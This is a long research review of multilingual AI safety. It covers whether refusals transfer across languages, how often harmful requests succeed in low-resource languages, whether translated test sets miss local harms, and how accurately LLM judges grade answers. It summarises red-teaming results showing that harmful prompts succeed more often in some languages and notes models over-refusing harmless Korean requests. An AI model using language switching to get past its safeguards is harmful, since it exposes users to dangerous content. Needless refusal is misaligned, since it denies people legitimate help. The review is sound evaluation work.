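These methods remove most of the writing but still need some human work. Self-distillation depends on good translations of the harmful requests, and according to its paper, poor ones could damage the result. All three training methods were tested on MultiJail, which exists because native speakers translated its prompts. LoDNA needed native speakers to correct and adapt the translations.

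Without such a test set, it is difficult to know whether transfer has worked. MultiJail does not cover Urdu, Pashto or Kurdish, so Bu and colleagues' results for those languages come from 180 test prompts that GPT-4o translated. GPT-4o also graded the answers, so the reliability of the rise from 12.2% to 97.2% in Kurdish depends on how well it translates and grades Kurdish text.

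## How large the gap is in current models

New safety data in a language can only fix failures that a model still makes in that language. If a model answers 3% of harmful requests in English and 4% in Swahili, even perfect Swahili data would close a gap of just one percentage point. If it answers 30% in Swahili, the same data could close a gap of 27 points.

The best fix also depends on whether the failures are spread evenly across requests. If a model is slightly too permissive about everything in Swahili, it probably needs more general safety training, which transfer from English might provide cheaply. But if it handles most Swahili requests well and fails badly on a few, someone has to find those few. The case for paying native speakers in every language is therefore strongest if the gap is large and uneven.

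### Separating the causes of a failure

An attack success rate combines failures that have different causes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to separate those causes. This method from educational testing estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the students are language models, and a safe answer counts as correct.

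The Stanford University researchers tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on the 315 MultiJail prompts in English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They ran each model at two to four settings for how randomly it picks words, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses.

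The formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

As in the DPO formula, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- θ: how safe the model is in general
- δ: how much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this model is in the given language than in English
- β: how hard it is to answer this prompt safely in English
- γ: how much harder the language makes every prompt, for all models
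- τ: the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language, after allowing for everything else
- α: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose a model has a θ of 2, and a prompt has an α of 1 and a β of 0.

| Case | Calculation | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | σ(2 − 0) = σ(2) | 0.88 |
| Swahili, with δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.2 | σ(1.7 − 0.2) = σ(1.5) | 0.82 |
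| Swahili, with τ = 1.5 as well | σ(1.7 − 1.7) = σ(0) | 0.50 |

The language-wide deficit lowers the chance of a safe answer by 6 percentage points, and the prompt-specific gap lowers it by another 32. A τ of 1.5 is large but not rare. In the quarter of results with the largest prompt-specific gaps, the average size was about 1.6.

The two problems need different fixes. A language-wide deficit affects every prompt, so broad training in the language should help, and which harmful requests the training covers may not matter much. A prompt-specific gap might come from one slang word that the model doesn't recognise in Swahili. Training on thousands of extra refusals on other subjects might not fix that gap, so the developer needs someone who knows which concept the model missed.

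If a model fails on many Javanese prompts, it may have a general difficulty with Javanese or a separate problem with each prompt, and in practice it is hard to tell which. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and assumed that their τ was close to zero. They tested this method on simulated data where they knew the right answer. When half the prompts had gaps, all in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors were wrong. In simulations that resembled the real data, between 3% and 27% were wrong. The split between language-wide and prompt-specific gaps is therefore a reasonable but rough estimate.

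### Models that failed most often in English

Many of the 61 model configurations did worst in a low-resource language, as earlier research would suggest, and the GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 configurations were most vulnerable in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones.

Grok was much less safe in English, where its configurations gave unsafe answers to an average of 22.0% of the prompts, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts explains little of the difference, since correcting for it changed each figure by less than one percentage point. The developer of a model like this should fix its English training before working on Bengali safety data.

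The figure of 22 makes the reversal look more common than it is, because the 16 Grok configurations are four models at four settings each. When each model is counted once, six of 16 did worst in English.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, and again found 22 configurations that did worst in English, this time out of 53. They take this as evidence that the reversal isn't a quirk of Grok's behaviour on MultiJail. However, the XSafety list includes eight GPT configurations that weren't on the MultiJail list and has eight fewer Grok configurations, so a model's worst language seems to depend partly on the prompts used.

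Nobody has explained the reversal. English speakers wrote the MultiJail prompts, so the requests may work better in English than in translation. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, partly because the reversal also appeared on XSafety, whose creators used Google Translate instead of human translators. But machine translation can weaken a request too, so the XSafety result doesn't rule out this explanation.

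Most of the models other than Grok had low failure rates. Averaged over the ten languages, the rates were 2.3–4.4% for the Claude configurations, about 3% for DeepSeek, 4.2–6.6% for GPT and 3.5–11.8% for Gemini. In 2023, Deng and colleagues measured an average of about 10% for ChatGPT on the same prompts in the nine languages other than English. The grading differed, so the comparison is loose, but there are probably fewer failures left for new data to fix than there were three years ago, at least in these languages.

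### Which prompts fail, and why

Prompt-specific gaps were most common in two low-resource languages, Javanese and Swahili. Excluding the anchors, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili had a prompt-specific gap (τ) larger than the language-wide effect. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, which include Italian, Chinese and Bengali. Bengali is also low-resource, so these gaps are not equally common in all low-resource languages.

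Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. A developer who knows only that a prompt is in Swahili and concerns weapons therefore can't predict well whether its gap is unusual. A person or a program has to test each prompt individually.

Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps tended to involve physical crimes, such as theft, while gaps for discrimination were smaller. The evidence about theft is weaker than this suggests, because translations of a single question about stealing a car account for at least eight of the 18 theft entries among the 100 largest gaps. Without them, the average gap for the theft entries would fall from 4.0 to about 2, no higher than the average for discrimination.

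Bad translation was part of the problem with that question. In Bengali, it became a question about how to warm the car up, and illegal drugs became medicines in another Bengali prompt. A model that answers such prompts helpfully may have done nothing wrong, so some of the apparent safety gap comes from faults in the test. The researchers found six severe mistranslations like these among the prompts with extreme gaps. But the Thai version of the car question wasn't one of them, and its gap was almost as large as the Bengali version's.

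Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Better translation would remove some of the worst outliers, but most of the gap would remain.

The errors also show the risk of relying on native speakers without checking their work. Native speakers translated MultiJail, but when three other native speakers rated 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, they found noticeable problems in 11%, including 40 translations they rated poor or unintelligible.

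The same three people looked at 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme gaps. They saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these referred to American slurs or institutions that mean little elsewhere, and five made a request that sounded less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual in the other language. They found no such mismatch in the other 18. This gives some support to the idea that native speakers can diagnose failures, but the sample is tiny, with one rater per language. Nobody did the same for Javanese or Swahili, where prompt-specific gaps were most common and a native speaker might have found the most.

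Other results favour cheaper methods. Models that refused one type of harm generally refused the others, so safety behaved mostly like a single trait. In a statistical analysis of the MultiJail answers, the strongest common factor was 7.4 times as large as the next. This supports the argument for transfer, which is that one refusal mechanism handles many harms. On XSafety the ratio was only 3.3, just above the researchers' threshold of 3. The MultiJail prompts were all originally written in English, so the result does not show that models treat local harms in the same way.

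The formula also predicted answers that the researchers had held back. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the full formula scored 0.940, and the version without τ scored 0.888. When the researchers held back an entire language, the formula still scored 0.875. A developer could therefore predict many of a model's failures in a new language from its results in other languages, then pay native speakers to investigate the rest.

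Safety testing in low-resource languages should repeat each prompt. Models gave a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next more often in these languages than in others, so a single attempt could easily miss a failure.

### What laboratories publish

The models in the Stanford study are mostly small or fast versions from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newest Claude model tested is Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with Haiku 5.5. Larger and newer models may have smaller gaps, but these results can't confirm that.

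Developers often publish safety results for new models without saying how those results vary by language. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections and refused only 0.33% of the legitimate ones. The summaries of Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 don't break down any results by language, and they refer readers to longer documents, called system cards, for the full evaluations. A Hausa speaker cannot tell from the summary alone whether the election result would hold in Hausa.

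Even when a laboratory publishes figures by language, they may not measure safety. For its 2024 GPT-4o system card, OpenAI tested models in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, using a new reading test and translations of two existing question sets. On one of the tests, GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 in English, 58.5 in Hausa, 42.7 in Amharic and 37.4 in Northern Sotho. These scores measure how accurately the model answered questions, not whether it would refuse a harmful request. The tests also left out many languages, including Bengali, Javanese, Igbo and Zulu.

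Anthropic published a study in July 2026 that covered more languages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Lost In Translation*, it sampled nearly 310,000 real conversations with Claude in the 20 most common languages. Claude's answers leaned towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian. These results don't cover refusals or accuracy, and the 20 most common languages exclude most low-resource ones.

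The industry has at least acknowledged the need for evaluations in under-represented languages through the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, which cites these commitments, also notes that tests of cyber and weapons capabilities are especially concentrated in English.

Testing a model on its own may also overstate the risk in a finished product, where a guard model can block a harmful answer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the guard model Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages. But the multilingual training data for guard models is largely machine-translated from English, so a guard model may perform poorly even in a language it covers.

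### Why other studies find larger gaps

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. On requests they had handled safely in English, the models answered unsafely in the other languages between 21.9% and 44.4% of the time on average, depending on the model. Migone warns against ranking the models by these rates, because nine of the ten changed places when the rates were calculated differently from the same answers. Migone's employer, Welo Data, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells multilingual data, and it used an earlier version of the research in its publicity (Welo Data, 2026).

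These rates are much higher than Stanford's, largely because they measure something different. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests unsafely in English, and a different 20 unsafely in Hausa. An ordinary comparison shows no gap, since the rate is 20% in both languages. Migone would set aside the 20 requests answered unsafely in English and count the 20 unsafe Hausa answers among the other 80, a rate of 25%.

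This measure helps find requests that become unsafe in translation. But it leaves out every request that failed in English, so it cannot show that a model is worse in English, as Grok was in the Stanford study. It could also give a rate above zero if testers asked the same questions in English again, since models don't always give the same answer.

The studies also tested different languages. Only three of Stanford's ten (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) fall below Deng and colleagues' 0.1% threshold, while all but one of Migone's 79 are low-resource. Some of the difference in results may therefore be a real gap in languages that the Stanford researchers didn't test. Bad translation may also explain some of it, because Migone could not fully separate the pattern across language families from breakdowns in translation.

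*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a multilingual exercise in which human graders found a smaller gap. Safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, although the difference varied by type of harm. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations.

The kind of task can matter as much as the language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight (at most 11%) in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. *Lumen-bench* (2026) gave the same model tools, so that it could act on requests as well as answer them. It took harmful actions in 40.22% of the Hindi requests it completed, compared with 1.23% of the English ones. The two papers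 used different prompts, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who tested only the model's written answers could badly underestimate the risk.

Llama's Hindi result was atypical of the models in *Lumen-bench*. *Lumen-bench* compared each model's results in English with its results in four other languages, and the evidence for a gap depended on the language and on the instructions the models were given. The gap already varied by model in 2024, when *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* tested five models in the 24 official languages of the European Union. It found that attacks succeeded more often in lower-resource languages against only two of them, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. It found no evidence that any of the five refused harmless requests more often in those languages.

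A model with a good average can also still do badly in one language. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the attack success rate of Apertus-v1.5-8B was 0% in Albanian but 17.2% in Amharic.

Developers therefore need to measure the gap for each model and language before deciding how much data to buy. Grok's good results in Bengali, for example, don't show that it would be safe in Igala. For many languages, developers would have to build the test first. The Stanford study doesn't cover Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo or Igala, and *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that refusals that work in English often fail in these languages. In Yoruba, some of what looks like safety is a failure to understand the prompt, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026).

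## Whether translated prompts miss local harms

The claim that translated prompts miss local harms can mean that local harms exist, that translated test sets omit them, or that models handle them worse than other harms. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for all three. But if models handled local harms as well as global ones, a test set without local harms would still represent a model's safety fairly. Showing that models handle local harms worse requires comparing the two, and a fair comparison is hard to design.

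### Harms that English writers would not think of

Local harms are easy to demonstrate. In a 2025 case study of GPT-OSS-20B in Hausa, Inuwa-Dutse found that the model recommended toxic local products as safe. A test translated from English would probably miss this error, because an English-speaking test writer might ask about bleach but is unlikely to have heard of these products. Only the products are local, however, since poisoning is a harm everywhere. The case study also can't show that the model judges Hausa products less accurately than American ones, which would require matching questions about American products.

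Some harms have no real English counterpart. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) hired 50 students from South-East Asia to help build a seven-country test for guard models. The students came up with 1,338 local topics and wrote safe and harmful prompts about them, and the researchers also compiled lists of things people should not do in each country. The prompts cover matters such as breaking Myanmar's customs for giving alms to monks. But most of the harms are more familiar, such as violent crime, fraud and false information about elections. Of the 15 kinds of harm in the writers' guidelines, all except taboo would make sense anywhere.

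Test sets translated from English are almost certain to leave out such taboos. Tasawong and colleagues compared the students' prompts, in English, with a set of general prompts taken from English datasets. They found that 48% of the distinct words in the students' prompts did not appear in the general set. Many of these words were names of festivals, dishes and places. This shows that the students' prompts covered different subjects, but not necessarily new harms.

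The omission also depends more on who wrote the original text than on translation itself. *SEA-Guard* says that machine translation omits local subjects, and this is true if the source is an American dataset. But translating the English queries that African professionals wrote for the Amplify Initiative would keep their local content.

### Why a higher failure rate may not come from culture

Comparing a model's failure rates on translated and native-authored prompts is the obvious way to test whether it handles local harms worse, but the results are hard to interpret because the two sets usually differ in topic and severity as well as in origin.

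Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests about fraud and 25% of requests for insults, whether the prompts are translated or written by native speakers. It would fail on 9% of a translated set with 80 fraud requests and 20 insult requests, and on 21% of a native set with the proportions reversed. The native prompts would look more than twice as hard, but only because more of them ask for insults.

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. Its dataset contains 45,000 entries in 12 languages, two of which, Bengali and Malay, the researchers classify as low-resource. Some entries are translations of English prompts, others are translations adapted to the local culture, and the rest are native. The native material came largely from forums and social media, and the researchers used two guard models to pick out the harmful items. The native entries may therefore be harsher than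 the translated ones, and they began as posts to other people rather than requests to a chatbot. The filtering could also have removed the most interesting cases, because the guard models would have discarded any local insult they failed to detect.

People who inspected samples found errors in 71% of a model's unaided translations into Bengali and 36% of those into Malay. A longer process of automated criticism and revision cut these rates to 12% and 3%. Even so, a model may do worse on some translated prompts simply because they are badly written.

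GPT-4o had a vulnerability score of 15.6 in English and 24.5 in Bengali, where lower is safer. But Ning and colleagues report results only by language and topic, so we can't tell whether native prompts caused more failures than translated ones. The entries have severity labels, so it should be possible to make a fairer comparison between native and translated entries of the same topic and severity.

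### Guard models and South-East Asian taboos

Tasawong and colleagues report results separately for translated and local prompts. Their general set uses prompts from three English datasets, which Google Translate translated into the local languages and annotators then edited. The students wrote the second set themselves, in both English and their own language. For the third set, a model turned the lists of things not to do into English prompts, which people translated.

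The table gives average scores across 24 models that the researchers used to classify prompts as safe or harmful. The score, out of 100, measures how well a model ranks harmful prompts above safe ones.

| Prompts | Share labelled harmful | Score in English | Score in local languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, translated | 58% | 87.9 | 82.5 |
| Local, written by students | 50% | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| Local taboos | 22% | 51.7 | 46.1 |

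The models did better on prompts written by native speakers than on translated ones. In the local languages, this was true of every model but one. The students had to write a clearly safe prompt and a clearly harmful one on the same subject, so the difference may have been easy to see. Local names evidently don't confuse guard models much when the intent is plain.

The models scored about 36 points lower on the taboo prompts than on the general set. Tasawong and colleagues see this as a critical gap in the models' understanding of the region. However, random guessing would also produce a drop of about 36 points, because its score would roughly equal the percentage of harmful prompts in each set, which is 58 for the general set and 22 for the taboos.

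That does not mean the models handled both sets equally well, since the taboo set left them more room to improve on a random score. In the local languages, they covered almost three-fifths of the distance between a random score and a perfect one on the general set, but less than a third on the taboos. The taboos were probably harder, but by less than the raw scores suggest. The taboo prompts are also weak evidence for native authorship, because a model wrote them from templates.

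A smaller experiment gives better evidence that local knowledge matters. The researchers gave three models the same taboo prompts, but added an instruction to consider the relevant country's norms. The score of a SEA-LION model, which had extra pre-training on South-East Asian text, rose by 7.3 points in the local languages and 3.5 in English. The scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which lacked this training, fell slightly. Since the prompts and labels did not change, differences in topic or severity can't explain these results. A likely explanation is that SEA-LION's training data contained more about those norms, but the experiment covered only three models.

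The results differ when models answer the students' prompts instead of classifying them. In the local languages, GPT-4.1 responded safely to 98.4% of the general prompts, 91.1% of the taboo prompts and 81.8% of the students' prompts. This seems to be direct evidence for the value of native-authored data, although the drop from the general prompts could be partly due to a stricter grader. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to grade answers to the general prompts and a Gemma model for the other two sets.

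The comparison between languages is more reliable, because every prompt exists in both English and a local language. Switching from English lowered the models' scores by a similar amount in all three sets, between 5 and a little over 6 points on average. If local content were especially hard to recognise in the local language, the drop should have been much larger for the local sets.

### The same dialogues in English and African languages

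*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages using the Amplify Initiative's queries. For each English query selected, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in the query's country. Two other models then wrote short conversations, one in which the chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks them. In one example, a young Nigerian is thinking of becoming a pastor because pastors seem to be rich. The rules forbid the chatbot to present the job as a path to quick wealth, but in the rule-breaking conversation it suggests that starting a ministry could be lucrative.

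Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the African languages, and an automated score filtered out poor translations. The test set has 2,307 items in those languages and 2,449 in English. A model has to decide whether each conversation breaks the rules.

The researchers measured performance with F1, the score that CultureGuard's developers also used. Its formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

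Suppose 100 conversations break the rules, and a model gives 50 warnings, of which 40 are correct. Its precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) is 80%, its recall (the share of violations that it catches) is 40%, and its F1 is about 53 out of 100. Because the F1 formula multiplies precision by recall, a model can't score well with only one of them high.

| Model | English | Rules in English, conversation in African language | Both in African language |
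|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard-8B | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| CultureGuard-8B | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.51 | 87.62 | 76.50 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |

NeMoGuard fell from 36.94 to 1.41, which made it practically useless. But it was a poor fit for the task even in English, because its fixed categories of harm don't include bad career advice. Fourteen of the 15 models tested did worse when everything was in an African language, and the median drop was 22 points.

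Abdullahi and colleagues present these results as evidence that guard models need local, expert-written safety data. But the English and African-language conversations came from the same African queries, so both had largely the same local content. The drop is therefore an effect of language, and perhaps partly of bad translation. Four native speakers checked the translations, one each for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, and each looked at only 20 items.

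In English, all seven general-purpose models scored above 94 on conversations about African religion, medicine, law and politics, which is evidence against the idea that models handle local content badly. English error rates were only slightly higher for culture and religion (6.27%) than for health (5.69%). But the models had written rules to apply, so they did not need to know local norms themselves. A guard model without such rules might do much worse.

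Most of the models also did better when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in an African language. A developer might therefore get good results by paying people in Ghana or Malawi to write local rules in English, at least until models improve in Akan and Chichewa.

### Changing language and setting separately

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, used a design that avoids much of the confound. They took 670 harmful requests that mentioned particular American people, places or institutions and produced four versions of each:

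| | American setting | South Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | Original request | Setting changed |
| Korean | Language changed | Both changed |

Native Korean speakers replaced each American reference with a comparable Korean one while keeping the harmful intent the same. Another 565 requests had no particular setting and only needed translating. If a model does worse on the Korean version, a different mix of topics can't be the reason.

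The researchers gave the requests to 14 models and scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how much dangerous detail it contained, with refusals scoring zero. Harm scores fell by about 4 points on average with the Korean setting and by about 10 points with the Korean language, although the researchers had expected the Korean setting to make the models less safe. In English, every model was safer with the Korean setting than with the American one.

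These prompts used manipulative tactics that the testers had refined against mostly American models, and the tactics may have been less effective after translation. To check this, Lee and colleagues reduced each request to one or two plain sentences. The models then complied only 9.6% of the time, and the average difference between English and Korean shrank to about 1 point. But the leading closed models, such as Claude and GPT-5.2, complied an average of 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while open models such as DeepSeek and Llama complied 6 points more often in Korean.

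Even a carefully matched test can therefore favour the original language of its prompts. Models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often, so some of their apparent safety in Korean was just caution. But when the researchers left out refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful answers in Korean.

Two other designs described earlier also hold the request constant. In MSafeTemp's fixed-wording comparison, local entries barely changed how often models failed, and LoDNA's literal and localised prompts had very similar representations inside the models. Together with the Korean results, these findings suggest that putting a local name into a familiar request does not usually make a model less safe.

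These results don't settle whether translated prompts miss harms that have no English counterpart. A matched pair needs two versions of the same harm, and there is no American version of breaking a Burmese almsgiving custom. Lee and colleagues point to two other Korean test sets where local prompts instead caused more failures. One of them, which also uses images, includes new questions about sensitive Korean history and social issues instead of Korean versions of existing ones. Models might be weakest on such questions, but the questions also differ from the general ones in topic, so topic is again a confound.

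In a better test of such harms, native speakers would write both global and local prompts, as they did for the Aya dataset, and then rate every prompt for severity and clarity. Researchers could compare global and local prompts with similar ratings. They could also give the model each prompt in English and in the native language, to see whether it lacks knowledge of a local custom or handles the language poorly.

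### Translated training data in Singapore

Translating local text for training data can also make a safety filter less accurate. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a content filter built for the Singapore government and trained mostly on comments from local online forums. Many of these comments are in Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and other languages. The team also had GPT-4o mini translate local comments into Malay and Tamil, hoping to improve the filter in those languages. Adding the translations lowered the filter's F1 score, so the team removed them.

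The comments came from Singaporeans, so this result doesn't show that translated data lacks local knowledge, though people sometimes cite it for that. After reading some of the translations, Tan and colleagues suspected that the model had softened the insults or misunderstood the context. If so, a comment could have kept its "harmful" label after losing what made it harmful, and the filter would have learned from a mislabeled example. A native speaker could have caught this by checking the translations, without writing anything new.

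A second result from the same project better supports the argument for local data. The filter had an average F1 of 80.3 when trained only on local comments and 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets. Combining the two raised the average only to 81.5. However, some of the local data's advantage may come from its quantity and its similarity to the test material, because the final training set had about six times as much local text as public English text, and most of the tests were also Singaporean.

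The filter worked well in Chinese and Malay, even though almost none of its training text was purely in either language. It remained weak in Tamil, with an F1 of 66.6 on one Singaporean test, compared with 88.1 in Singlish. Tan and colleagues want to find better Tamil translations.

### When native speakers disagree

These tests all assume that someone can say which prompts are harmful. That is easy for prompts about bomb-making but often isn't for prompts about local taboos, even for people from the same country.

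Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators label each of their taboo prompts as safe, sensitive or harmful. Every prompt concerned something that people supposedly should not do in a particular country, yet only 22% were labeled harmful. 25% were labeled safe and 52% sensitive, a label that also covered cases where the annotators reached no majority. One such dispute concerned criticism of Thailand's royal family. The researchers note that insulting the royal family has legal consequences in Thailand, whereas criticizing it is legal but still seems inappropriate to some Thais.

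Relying on a single native author would have hidden this disagreement. Someone who reveres the monarchy might write training examples in which the model refuses all criticism of it, and another Thai person might regard those refusals as censorship. Even the students' supposedly clear-cut prompts include doubtful cases, such as one labeled harmful for mocking a Thai museum as creepy and not worth visiting.

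The labels also varied between countries. Annotators called 40% of the Philippine taboo prompts harmful but only 4% of those from Myanmar. The Philippine prompts may have covered more serious matters, or the two groups may have had different standards. All the annotators were students at leading universities, so older or more religious people might have labelled the prompts differently.

Guard models only output "safe" or "harmful", so the researchers then had to decide how to score the sensitive cases. They counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. Under that rule, a perfect guard model would allow a Thai user's request for criticism of the royal family, then block the reply if the annotators had called it sensitive. More than half of the taboo prompts were sensitive, so the choice of rule could easily change how well a model appears to do.

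Written rules like those Abdullahi and colleagues used make such choices visible, since anyone can read them and object. But in that project, GPT-5 wrote the rules for queries written by African professionals. For contested subjects, developers would do better to hire several native speakers with different views and record where they disagree. The model could then learn to discuss the royal family carefully instead of refusing.

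## Whether answers can be graded without native speakers

Most multilingual safety tests produce more answers than people could read, so researchers have another model grade them. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for this in the Stanford study.

If nobody involved speaks the language, a model may pass a safety test because it did not understand the requests or because the judge misread its answers. In the second case, the model is already giving harmful answers that nobody has noticed.

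### Incomprehension that passes for safety

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, published in October 2026, measured comprehension and harm separately in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. The researchers wrote 228 of the study's 400 harmful English prompts and adapted the rest from existing datasets, adding Nigerian groups, institutions and materials. A native speaker translated the prompts into Pidgin from scratch. For Yoruba, a linguist corrected Google Translate's output, so some English phrasing may have survived.

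The researchers gave the prompts to six models. Two native speakers per language then graded the answers for harm, helpfulness and comprehension, and a third person settled disagreements. The published rates come from a 30% sample, or about 120 answers for each model in each language.

If a model has to understand a prompt before it can answer harmfully, a simple correction is possible:

corrected rate = attack success rate / comprehension rate

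The result is the share of understood prompts that the model answered harmfully. The table applies this to the published figures.

| Model | English: harmful | English: understood | English: corrected | Yoruba: harmful | Yoruba: understood | Yoruba: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Aya 101 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
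| GPT-4o mini | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.38 |

Qwen3-32B's corrected rate is about the same in Yoruba and English. Before the correction, the model looks far safer in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts. The apparent safety advantage in Yoruba also disappears after correction for Aya 101, an older Cohere model for 101 languages.

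GPT-4o mini does worse in Yoruba than in English, with or without the correction. It refused 47% of the English prompts but 1% of the Yoruba ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful answers less often than in English, so a model can get better at a language without becoming less safe in it.

The correction gives Llama 3.1 8B a share larger than 1, which is impossible. The graders scored harm and comprehension separately, so an answer could count as harmful even if it showed no understanding. This model sometimes just repeated the Yoruba prompt word for word. Under the grading rules, any text that someone could use as hate speech was harmful, so a repeated insult might have counted.

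GPT-4o mini's comprehension rates are also odd, because they imply that the model understands Yoruba better than English. The graders probably counted bare refusals as a failure to understand, since the share of English prompts that the model did not refuse, 53%, is close to its 50% comprehension rate. If so, the correction wrongly drops the refusals and makes the English rate too high. The true English rate would be nearer 0.18, and the gap with Yoruba would be wider than in the corrected figures. Gemini's refusals evidently did count as understanding, perhaps because it explained them.

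The numbers are also small. Qwen's corrected Yoruba rate is based on one harmful answer among about ten that showed understanding, so a second harmful one would have doubled it.

The correction is therefore more useful as a warning than as a measurement. When a model understands 8% of the prompts, a low harm rate is almost no evidence of how it would treat the other 92% if it understood them. The Pidgin results give some indication for Qwen, which understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts and answered 28% of them harmfully, more than twice its English rate.

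The six models are all small or old. Current models may understand Yoruba much better. If so, this problem has shrunk for Yoruba, though probably by less for languages with even less text.

A model can also check whether answers show misunderstanding, but it may miss some kinds. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check the Grok models' answers in four languages, and it found failures to understand in about 4% of the Javanese answers and fewer than 1% of the Bengali ones. It was told to treat every refusal as a sign of understanding, but a model can refuse a request it has misunderstood. In a test run by several governments, one model received a Telugu question about a Japanese student's ethnicity, garbled the names of the student and the school, and then refused on privacy grounds. Under its instructions, GPT-4.1 mini would have counted that refusal as a sign of understanding.

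### The governments' test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, published in January 2026, describes that test. Led by Singapore, AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Union ran it in early 2025. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. A third model and people at the institutes both graded the answers.

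Human graders rated an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable. Both models stayed within about 10–15% of their English results in every language, but the judge's reliability varied more.

| Language | Answers on which the judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
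| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The judge disagreed with people far more often in Japanese than in Swahili, even though Japanese has more text available. This comparison is rough because each language had its own graders, who may have been stricter or more lenient than others, and some languages had only part of the prompt set. The Cantonese test, for example, left out the jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages. France's institute reports that the judge and people agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but disagreed more about whether it was a refusal. The 8.3% disagreement rate for French may therefore combine the two questions.

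The true disagreement could be higher than the table shows. The graders could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, and some may have accepted a verdict they would not have reached themselves.

Many of the judge's errors had little to do with reading a foreign language. The most common disagreement involved answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. The judge often accepted the warning as enough, in English as well as in other languages. One such answer to a Telugu prompt was entirely in English. Because one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, the 15% figure is a poor measure of how well the judge reads Telugu.

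Other errors did depend on the language. In Swahili, the judge failed to recognise a refusal that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't". In Farsi, it usually missed refusals that didn't come at the start of an answer, but Farsi answers tend to explain first and decline later because a blunt refusal can seem rude. The judge also accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger with a Western name but rejected the Farsi version, in which he had an Afghan name.

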